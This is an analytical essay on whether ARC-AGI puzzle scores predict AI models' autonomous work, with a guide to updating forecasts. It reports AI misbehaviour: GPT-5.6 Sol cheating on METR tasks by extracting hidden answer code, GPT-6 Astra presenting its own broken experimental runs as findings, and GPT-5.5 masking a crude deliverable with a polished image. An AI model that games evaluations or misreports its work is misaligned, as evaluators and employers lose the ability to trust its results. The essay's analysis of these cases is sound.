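partial correlation = (r_PW − r_PG × r_WG) ÷ √((1 − r_PG²) × (1 − r_WG²))

*P* stands for puzzle scores, *W* for the quality of autonomous work and *G* for general capability. Each *r* is the ordinary correlation between two of them. Suppose puzzle scores and work quality correlate at 0.73. If each correlates with general capability at 0.85, the partial correlation is only 0.03, so puzzle scores add almost nothing to a prediction of work quality based on general capability. If each correlates with general capability at 0.70 instead, the partial correlation is 0.47, and puzzle scores add a good deal.

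Nobody appears to have published this figure for any version of ARC-AGI, or even the ordinary correlation between its scores and performance on long agent tasks. The available evidence comes from studies of benchmarks in general and from a few models with both puzzle scores and results on realistic work.

### What benchmarks have in common

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people do on mental tests. Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as math or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

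Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for the structure behind such correlations. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then another sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the rest as possible. The first of these components accounted for about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model rates highly on it by being good at nearly everything. Twelve benchmarks made up 80% of the weight, and none of them was an ARC-AGI test.

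The next component was barely larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights for agent tasks, such as simulated office work and computer use, and negative weights for some vision tests and very hard math. The post calls it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, while GPT-5 scored lowest.

If this component is real, two models with the same general capability could differ in how well they work as agents. The pattern was still visible in September 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on Epoch's general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering alone.

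The post suggests two explanations for the large general factor. In a "deep" world, one ability drives performance on all tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because companies pay to improve all of them at once. A model that learned to play unfamiliar games should also get better at office work in the deep world, but would need separate training for it in the contingent world. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic's investment in coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced math.

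The post proposes checking whether an unusual benchmark that models have not trained for correlates with the general factor. ARC-AGI-3 came fairly close to this in March 2026, when models that did well on most other tests scored below 1%. That result seems to favor the contingent view, but the harness discarded the models' reasoning, and the designers had chosen a format that current models found hard. The post had warned about this kind of selection, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract attention.

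Researchers also disagree about how many factors underlie the scores. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one analysis that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling) and another that found only one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied principal component analysis to 39 models and 14 benchmarks, treating each model release as a test-taker. But new models often build on earlier ones, and companies borrow each other's methods, so 39 releases provide less independent evidence than 39 people would.

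*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, comes closest to predicting work from benchmark scores. The researchers used its capability estimates to predict METR's time horizons. A single benchmark typically accounted for 62% of the variation in horizons, less than all the benchmarks combined. Some single benchmarks did better, but according to a reader's summary of the paper, these had at most 13 models in common with METR's data, so chance could explain their success.

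ARC-AGI-3 scores do not simply follow general capability. Lee's figures put GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 on the index, only 4 points below Astra. At the index's average rate of progress between mid-2024 and mid-2025, 4 points take about three months. Yet on ARC-AGI-3, with the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. (Epoch re-estimates the index as results come in, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Astra 169.)

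Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 157 on the index but scored 35.0% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize. Its lead over Sol may come from the harness, which the list doesn't specify. OpenAI estimates that Sol would have scored about 30% with the Provider Adapter. The games may therefore measure an ability that the index doesn't, but the index can't show whether that ability helps with real work.

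### Why scores that rise over time correlate

If ARC-AGI scores and a measure of office work each correlated with release date at 0.9, and nothing else connected them, they would still correlate with each other at 0.81 because newer models do better at both. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task. The METR horizons in its data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and it would be hard to find a test on which GPT-2 XL scored higher.

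The Remote Labor Index provides an example. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept. Human judges compare each result with the work of a paid professional. Here are four models, chosen as an illustration:

| Model | Available by | ARC-AGI-2 | Remote Labor Index |
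|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 31% | 1.25% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 52.9% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 68.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 89.2% | 15.8% |

Ranking the models by puzzle score gives exactly the same order as ranking them by their results on the freelance projects, but so does ranking them by release date. A better test would compare models released within a few weeks of each other, so that age could explain very little of the difference in their results.

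### A low score from a capable model

GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example of a model whose low score was misleading. It scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month that OpenAI credited it with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in graph theory. The conjecture is that every network without a bridge (a link whose removal would split the network in two) has a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice.

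Sol had also won a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game that came out after its training data ended, so it was not generally bad at games or unable to cope with anything new.

A proof is still not the same as autonomous work, because a mathematical problem has a precise goal and an answer that people can check. METR's time horizons cover a wider range of software tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluator first estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each task, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is:

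chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here *t* is the expert's time, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is 50%. A model with a horizon of 11 hours therefore fails about half of the tasks that take an expert 11 hours, so nobody could rely on it to do such a task unsupervised.

For Sol, METR found that the horizon depended mostly on how it treated cheating:

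| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and its software tasks stop being a reliable measure well below 270 hours. But even the low end of the standard estimate, five hours, is ten times the 30-minute limit people had for an ARC-AGI-3 game. A forecaster who inferred from the 7.8% that Sol could not handle long tasks would have been wrong, at least for software.

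METR counted it as cheating when a model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task did not allow. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Cheating also limits Sol's autonomy, because an employer who knew about it would have to check how Sol obtained each result.

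### High scores and work that still needs fixing

By the autumn, several models had scored close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, so researchers could check whether high-scoring models also worked well autonomously. Results were mixed even on a different kind of game. Mantell and Stewart report on SpireClimb, in which models play the card-based strategy game Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where the best human players win an estimated 85%.

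These figures are consistent with Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score. The ARC baseline comes from first-time players, while these figures compare Astra with top players, who have presumably practiced for years. Astra may learn a game better than an ordinary newcomer does and still play much worse than an expert.

The tasks most like ordinary office work come from Epoch AI, which tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), six models attempted tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Mantell and Stewart add that there were 11 tasks, and that each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

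GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of Epoch's quality criteria. Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if the model's work met 100% of them. Hong and colleagues say that if a person had submitted the same work, every task would have been sent back for revision or failed. They also caution that the models may have met the easier criteria first, so a score of 65% doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to automation.

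One of Astra's mistakes is particularly relevant to ARC-AGI-3. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. ARC-AGI-3's games reward players for noticing when their explanation is wrong, and Astra is very good at that. But a wrong explanation in a game soon leads to a move that doesn't work, while nothing in the experiment forced Astra to reconsider.

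The study got the same overall result in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two were nearly equal on Epoch's index. In analyzing a data center, two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

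There were no complete successes partly because of which tasks Epoch chose. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Like a new version of ARC-AGI, the study leaves out some of what models can already do. It also has few tasks, all from one research organization with its own standards.

The Remote Labor Index covers more kinds of work, including architecture, animation, audio and 3D design. Fable 5 reached 15.8%, the highest rate in the Center for AI Safety's latest results. About five out of six of its freelance projects were not as good as the professional's work, even though it had done well on the grid puzzles. The setup was fairly generous, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a critic agent that reviewed drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of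 $150 per project, three times the usual amount, because it costs more to run.

Some failures were easy to miss. For one bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety had calibrated on older models gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the human judges' 6.3%. Real work often lacks a reliable automatic check like the one that ends a level in a game.

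Time horizons don't reliably predict success on this work either. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that took professionals longer. Models still couldn't do some jobs that a skilled person finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes to finish some work that would take a person hours. A forecaster therefore can't assume that METR's measure predicts performance on all remote work better than puzzle scores do.

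Still, the rate has risen fast, from 2.5% for the best agent when the index came out to 15.8% less than a year later. Part of the gain came from improvements the Center for AI Safety made to the software around the models.

### Doing easy things every time

Long tasks also require consistency, since one careless mistake can spoil hours of work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families of four, and questions within a family differ only in details such as names or layout.

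The five best of the 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on the usual measure, the chance that a single answer is correct. Kelly and colleagues also calculated the chance that a model would get a whole family of four questions right when it answered each one four times. The top five averaged 85.8% on that measure.

If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right in only 61% of families. The actual figure is much higher because the models' errors were concentrated in certain families. This is better for employers than scattered errors, since they may be able to learn which tasks to keep for people. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. ARC Prize designed its games to avoid testing perception, so a perfect ARC-AGI-3 score would not rule out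 this weakness.

The comparison with people is less clear. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' single-answer scores. No one answered the same question twice, so the study doesn't show whether people are more consistent than models. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model in their test panels had got wrong, which makes the exam harder for AI than a random set of easy questions.

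### Evidence that the scores do track autonomy

The best evidence that the puzzle scores predict autonomy comes from a hacking test. In the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), models had to break into a simulated company network without human help. The network was the institute's hardest, and its designers had not planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose last run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem.

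Scores on the network test and ARC-AGI-3 thus jumped between the same two models, while Epoch's general index rose by only 4 points. The two jumps may be related, because an intruder in an unfamiliar network has to explore it, work out how its parts behave and plan a route to a goal, much as a player of ARC-AGI-3 does. The network run could also take hours. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the quickest time as 5 hours 18 minutes.

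But the comparison involves only three models, all from OpenAI. All twelve successes were on one network, so they show that the result is repeatable but not that the model would succeed on other networks. The institute counted only complete success, so Sol may have come close without receiving credit. OpenAI may also have improved Astra's hacking skills through separate training. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching, that the models ran with their safeguards switched off, and that a setup error gave them a head start.

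METR's latest time horizons also point to growing autonomy. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In 2026, horizons continued to grow exponentially at a fairly steady rate, while the best ARC-AGI-3 score stayed below 2% until June and then passed 60% within three months.

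METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR, but its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results match Epoch's finding that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones.

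A third piece of favorable evidence comes from GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores with the Provider Adapter would suggest. However, it describes Astra as bad at software engineering, and Kan and colleagues chose fields in which they expect the strongest models to have the most impact.

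### The models that have both kinds of score

The table brings together ARC-AGI-3 scores and results on realistic tasks. The Epoch column gives the average share of quality criteria met.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | Remote Labor Index | Epoch's work tasks | UK network test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26% or less | – | 4.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – | 6.3% | – | – |
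| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – | 8.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) | – | – | failed every run |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | – | 65% (October) | solved in all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | – | 65% (November) | solved in all 12 runs |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | – | about 82% (November) | – |

No measure of work has results for more than three of these models. The three with Remote Labor Index results rank in the same order on ARC-AGI-3, but three models would rank in the same order on two unrelated tests one time in six by chance. The models were also released in that order, and their ARC-AGI-3 scores are so low that a few lucky levels could have changed the ranking.

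GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 make a more useful comparison because they came out within about a week of each other. Fable did much better on Epoch's tasks. Its ARC-AGI-3 score is also higher than Astra's with the Standard harness, but slightly lower with the Provider Adapter, so the puzzle scores appear to predict the Epoch result only with the Standard harness.

The Standard harness may be the better guide here because it leaves a model to decide what to write down for later, which also matters in a long office task. But Astra ranks first on GDPx, which matches the order under the Provider Adapter rather than the Standard harness. With two harnesses and two studies of work, a reader could use this one pair of models to argue that either harness is the better guide.

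A study would need about 30 models to have the standard 80% chance of detecting a moderate partial correlation of 0.5, if one exists. ARC Prize's list already has 19 entries with ARC-AGI-3 scores since July. Studies of real work cover fewer models, because people have to grade the results by hand and each project can take a model many hours.

### What the games leave out

Autonomous work has several features that ARC-AGI-3 lacks, and some of the failures described above involve them:

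- **Open-ended goals.** Every game has a fixed goal, even if the player has to discover it. When METR asked for a useful new evaluation, the models had to decide what would be worth measuring, and none of them succeeded.
- **Changing rules.** A new level may add a mechanic, but what a player has already learned stays true. In a job, a client may change the brief halfway through, or a software update may break a method that worked the day before.
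- **Other people.** The games include guards and patrols, which follow fixed patterns. They have no customers to question, colleagues to persuade or opponents who change their tactics in response.
- **Long duration.** A game takes a person half an hour at most, while a project that lasts for weeks requires a worker to remember earlier decisions and keep to a plan after many interruptions.
- **Costly errors.** A wasted move lowers the score slightly, and some games let the player undo it. Deleting a customer's records or publishing a false result can do more harm than hours of good work can make up for.

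The UK network test resembles the games in most of these respects. It had a definite goal, no defenders and no real company to damage. Its results rose with ARC-AGI-3 scores. Results on Epoch's tasks, which require more judgment about what counts as good work, had a much weaker connection to those scores. ARC-AGI-3 may therefore predict autonomy on well-defined problems better than on open-ended ones.

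Researchers could test this by adding the missing features to a task one at a time. They might first ask models to break into an undefended simulated network, then add a security team that responds to the attack, and finally ask for a report that helps the company decide what to fix. If models with high ARC-AGI-3 scores kept their advantage only in the first version, researchers would know which parts of real work the games fail to predict.

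## What a forecaster should infer from a new score

A new puzzle score should change a forecast only to the extent that the score is more likely in one future than in another. These steps lead from a headline to a revised probability:

1. Find the test version, the set of tasks, the harness, the cost and the human baseline.
2. Find an earlier score obtained under the same conditions, and compare the new one only with that.
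3. Look up what people expected before the result, preferably in forecasts with dates and probabilities.
4. Estimate how probable the result was if the forecast event is going to happen, and how probable it was if the event isn't.
5. Allow for related evidence that the forecast already includes.
6. Update the probability.

In November 2026, for example, headlines announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. That score came from the Provider Adapter, with which GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9%, leaving almost no room for improvement. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 62.7% to 70.3%. A gain of 7.6 points between successive models, each probably run once per setting, would be unsurprising whether or not AGI is near, so the first perfect score on the benchmark was almost no reason to change a forecast.

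Skipping the second step can even make AI seem to have become worse when it has not. Vahdati and colleagues give a best AI score of about 13% on ARC-AGI-3, while ARC Prize reported 0.26% at the benchmark's launch in March 2026. The higher score came from StochasticGoose, a contest entry that played six preview games in July 2025. ARC Prize's figure was for a general-purpose model that played different games.

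### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster is estimating the chance that AI will be able to do most remote jobs by the end of 2030. Before seeing any ARC-AGI-3 scores, the forecaster puts it at 30% (all the probabilities in this example are invented). The new evidence is a jump from below 1% in March 2026 to a verified score of at least 50% before the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra achieved this in September with either harness.

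The update depends on two estimates. The hit rate is the probability of the jump if AI will be able to do most remote jobs by the deadline. The false-alarm rate is the probability of the same jump if it won't. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which turns the old odds into new ones:

new odds = old odds × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The forecaster chooses a hit rate of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3. Out of 1,000 imagined futures, AI meets the deadline in 300, and 150 of those include the jump. It misses the deadline in the other 700, and 210 of those include the jump. The jump therefore happens in 360 futures, and AI meets the deadline in 150 of them, or about 42%.

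Another reader accepts the 30% and the hit rate of 0.5 but thinks such a jump would be very rare if AI were going to fall short, so chooses a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Only 35 of the 700 disappointing futures then include the jump, and the probability rises to 150 ÷ 185, or about 81%.

The two readers disagree only about the false-alarm rate. With everything else unchanged, it has this effect:

| False-alarm rate | Revised probability |
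|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 68% |
| 0.05 | 81% |

Changing the hit rate would not close the gap between the two readers. The cautious reader's answer would be 56% if they raised the rate from 0.5 to 0.9, and the confident reader's would still be 72% if they lowered it to 0.3.

### How often scores jump when AI falls short

Earlier versions of the test provide some evidence about the false-alarm rate. Models passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 and on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2026, but AI could not do most remote jobs on either date. Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, completed 4.2% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. If each jump had only a 5% chance of happening without broad ability at work, the chance of both happening would be about 1 in 400.

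The two jumps may not have been false alarms, because the forecast is about 2030 and they could have been early steps toward AI that meets that deadline. But they still show that a model can saturate a version of the test years before it could do most jobs. Progress could stall after that point, so a jump is also likely in many futures where AI misses the deadline. A fast jump isn't certain, though, since ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed near zero for about four years.

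Systems with little general ability have also done fairly well on the grid puzzles. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a system with no neural network that searches for short programs to explain the example grids. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks using 30 seconds of CPU time on each. These results raise the false-alarm rate for a moderate score on ARC-AGI-2, but only slightly for a high score on ARC-AGI-3.

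Frieder's contest entry, a cut-down open model that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard, is closer to the case in the example. But its developers built the surrounding software for the contest, so the result is better evidence about custom systems than about a general model in the Standard harness.

Another reason to expect false alarms is that the tests may lack construct validity, meaning they may not measure the ability they are supposed to measure. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the grid puzzles have a very specific structure, because each has a single correct solution and the solver must find the simplest rule that produces it. Many jobs have neither feature. A marketing plan can be good in several incompatible ways, and the simplest explanation of a drop in sales may be wrong. A system could therefore master problems with this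 structure and still do poorly at those jobs. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are less restricted, but they too have fixed rules and a definite way to win.

Information about training would help settle the dispute. If OpenAI showed that it had not trained Astra on similar games, the forecaster might lower the false-alarm rate to 0.2, which would raise the probability from 30% to 52%. If OpenAI had trained it on millions of such games, the jump would have been likely in either kind of future. With a false-alarm rate of 0.45, the probability would rise only to 32%.

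### Checking the estimates against earlier expectations

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate together imply an overall probability for the jump. That probability is 36% for the cautious reader, because the jump happens in 360 of the 1,000 futures, and 18.5% for the confident reader. Forecasters can compare these figures with what people expected at the time.

Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* asked about almost exactly this event. At some point between mid-April and the end of June 2026, its traders put the probability of a verified 50% before January 2027 at about 52%. Anyone who agreed with them, and who started from 30% on remote jobs, could not reasonably end up at 81%. The revised probability is the old one multiplied by the hit rate and divided by the overall chance of the jump:

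0.30 × hit rate ÷ 0.52

This is only 58% even with a hit rate of 1, and 40% with a more plausible hit rate of 0.7. The confident reader must therefore believe that the traders were much too optimistic about the games, even though the jump happened with four months to spare.

That belief has some basis, because few people had traded on the question and they were using play money. But a forecaster who wants to make a large update should be able to cite an earlier forecast showing that the result was surprising.

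The o3 result in 2024 passes this test better. The median forecast on Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* was July 2026 for ARC-AGI-1, and forecasters put only a 25% chance on a date before late June 2025. The question resolved on 20 December 2024. Only four people had made a forecast, and the title set no limit on cost, so o3's very expensive run could count. Still, the 2024 jump was a bigger surprise than the 2026 one and gave forecasters more reason to update.

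### A near-zero score on a new test

By the same calculation, a very low launch score is weak evidence about timelines. ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can do and AI can't, so the first scores are likely to be close to zero whether AI is four or forty years away from doing most remote jobs.

The table starts again from 30% and uses invented numbers. "Unselected" means the designers chose the tasks without knowing which ones AI models could solve.

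| Result at launch | Probability if AI meets the 2030 deadline | Probability if it doesn't | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero, on tasks selected because models fail them | 0.90 | 0.95 | 29% |
| Near zero, on unselected tasks | 0.20 | 0.60 | 12.5% |
| Well above zero, on tasks selected because models fail them | 0.10 | 0.05 | 46% |

A near-zero launch score lowers the probability in the 2030 forecast by only one percentage point, because the designers looked for tasks that AI would fail. It would lower the probability more if the tasks had not been selected this way. A high launch score would be surprising, because it would mean that the designers had failed to find such tasks.

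The scoring formula weakens the evidence further because, as momom2 objects, it is most informative only when a system approaches human performance.

If the designers built ARC-AGI-2 to resist the methods that had worked on ARC-AGI-1, one would expect every type of system to score lower on it. Several readers nevertheless took low scores as signs of a deep problem. In a survey of work up to February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues noted that every type of system scored far lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and concluded that this indicated "fundamental limitations in compositional generalization", the ability to combine known rules in new ways. They also listed interactive learning as unsolved.

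In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 "scandalous". The author was right that the score contrasted oddly with Sol's success in mathematics. But the level was less useful for forecasting than the direction, since the best score in April had been 0.5%. By September, the best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness.

A low score becomes more informative if it lasts. Suppose leading models had still scored below 5% a year after launch, despite companies having had time to respond. A forecaster might give that result a probability of 0.2 if AI will meet the deadline and 0.4 if it won't. The probability that AI will meet the deadline would then fall from 30% to 18%.

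### Counting the same evidence twice

When a company launches a model, its puzzle score, coding score and place on a composite index often rise together. A forecaster who treats each increase as separate evidence will update too much. If all three had the cautious reader's likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.3, multiplying the ratios would raise the probability from 30% to 66%.

That multiplication is valid only if the three results are independent given whether AI will meet the deadline. They usually aren't, because one improvement in training can produce all three. In December 2025, ARC Prize credited AI reasoning systems with progress on ARC-AGI-2, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score at a university programming contest. A composite index may also include the puzzle score.

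The remedy is to ask how surprising each new result is to someone who already knows the earlier ones. Here is the example again, with more invented numbers:

| Evidence | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle jump | 0.50 | 0.30 | 41.7% |
| Coding jump, given the puzzle jump | 0.90 | 0.80 | 44.6% |
| Higher index, given both jumps | 0.95 | 0.93 | 45.1% |

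The coding jump adds three points, and the index adds hardly anything. The order of the results doesn't matter, as long as the forecaster judges each in light of the ones before it. Someone who had already updated on Astra's coding ability should update less on its puzzle score.

The same problem arises with the mathematical proofs of 2026. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team believes that the AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, used the same abilities as the games in ARC-AGI-3: setting goals, planning, memory and exploration. If the team is right, the proofs and the games are not independent evidence for AGI, so a forecaster who had already taken the proofs into account would learn less from the games.

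Chollet moved his AGI forecast earlier because of Astra's score, so a forecaster who updates on both the score and Chollet's new date counts part of the evidence twice. Similar scores from other companies are some additional evidence, since they make it less likely that one company's special training explains the jump, but they aren't fully independent because companies copy one another's methods. Results on human-graded freelance projects are more independent, because practicing on grid games would do little to raise those grades directly.

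### Did the benchmarks predict earlier breakthroughs?

A new jump in ARC-AGI scores would deserve more weight if earlier scores had given advance warning of breakthroughs. ARC Prize claimed in March 2026 that earlier versions of the benchmark had "predicted and tracked" breakthroughs from reasoning models to coding agents. Prediction requires a statement or a change in scores before the breakthrough, detection means that scores change when it happens, and explanation comes afterwards. All three are useful, but only prediction gives a forecaster lead time.

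The best case for prediction concerns reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. ARC Prize says it launched its contest in June 2024 to test whether AGI would need new ideas, at a time when it thought progress had stalled and most people expected larger language models to be enough. Reasoning models then succeeded where larger models had not. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. ARC Prize deserves some credit for predicting which approach would fail, but it did not predict which would work or when, and almost any success could have counted as a new idea.

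A forecaster who relied on accuracy alone would have missed the new kind of model that OpenAI released in September 2024, its first reasoning model, o1-preview. ARC Prize tested it within about a day of its release and reported the results in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). According to prog.world's translated copy of that post, *OpenAI o1 Results, Testing, and Notes on the New Model*, o1-preview was about as accurate as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model, but took about ten times as long.

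ARC Prize did make one good prediction in that post: that charts plotting accuracy against computing time would become much more common. It based this forecast on how o1 worked, not on a trend in ARC-AGI scores.

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) described the benchmark as unbeaten as of 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later, OpenAI announced o3's scores. In a statement that Willison quotes, Chollet called the improvement "surprising" and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". Because the improvement surprised the person who designed the test, it is hard to say that the test predicted it.

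ARC-AGI-1 clearly detected a change in AI capabilities. When ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2, it claimed that ARC-AGI-1 had been the only benchmark to "pinpoint the exact moment" when AI moved beyond memorization. "Exact" is too strong, because the first reasoning model had come out three months before o3's result, but few tests showed the size of the change as plainly.

The claim about coding agents is weaker. Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, a month before ARC-AGI-2 existed. As programmers adopted such tools over the following months, the best models scored around 3% on the new test. Scores rose sharply near the end of the year.

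It is reasonable, in hindsight, to say that o3's jump on ARC-AGI-1, which came before Claude Code, revealed the reasoning ability that coding agents would need. But this would count as a prediction only if ARC Prize could show a forecast about coding agents from before they appeared. OpenAI also announced strong coding results for o3 on the same day as its puzzle scores, and those were more direct evidence.

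*ARC-AGI-3* supports a more modest claim than the announcement. Under the heading "Predictive power", the foundation credits the first two versions with "signaling and quantifying the arrival" of these advances, which describes detecting them rather than predicting them. A forecaster should therefore treat a jump in score as confirmation that something has changed, and should not assume it gives early warning of what comes next.

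### Writing a question about ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, so forecasters can record predictions before anyone knows the scores. A sound forecasting question would also fix the conditions in advance.

The creator of a Manifold question on when a model would reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3 had named ARC Prize's leaderboard as the authority. When ARC Prize changed the scoring rules in April, the creator wanted to keep the old ones but couldn't, because nobody outside the foundation could calculate the old scores for hidden games. People who had already traded ended up with bets on a slightly different question.

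Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* opened without a rule on whether a model in a third-party harness would count. The market's creator had seen that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 80% on the public games with a fairly simple harness. Worried that the question might become a race to submit a harness for verification, the creator leaned toward excluding models in third-party harnesses. Traders disagreed about how to define such systems.

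Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, did better with a question about the 2025 contest. *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* named the leaderboard column that would decide the answer and stated what would happen if the organizers disqualified an entry or postponed the deadline. Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) was similarly precise about the leaderboard and the date, 31 August 2025. The median forecast among its 124 forecasters was 24%. The contest's later winning score of 24.03% doesn't show that they were right, because it came from the private tasks and the question was about the public leaderboard.

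A question about ARC-AGI-4 could read: "Will ARC Prize publish a score of at least 50% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-4 for a model released by 31 December 2027?" These terms would go with it:

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Test set | Semi-private tasks only |
| Harness | The Standard harness or its direct successor, with no third-party software |
| Cost | No more than $50,000 for the whole run at retail prices |
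| Attempts | One run per reasoning setting; the best setting counts |
| Scoring | The rules in force when the question opens; void if they change and ARC Prize doesn't publish a score under the old ones |
| Dates | Model available to the public by 31 December 2027, score published by 31 January 2028 |
| Delay | Void if ARC-AGI-4 is not out by 30 June 2027 |

The extra month for publication matters because ARC Prize allows itself up to 30 days after a model's public release to publish a score. The cost limit also needs care because, according to its notes, the ARC Prize leaderboard only includes systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. GPT-6 Astra exceeded that limit, so a question that relied on the leaderboard alone could have led to a dispute over whether Astra counted.

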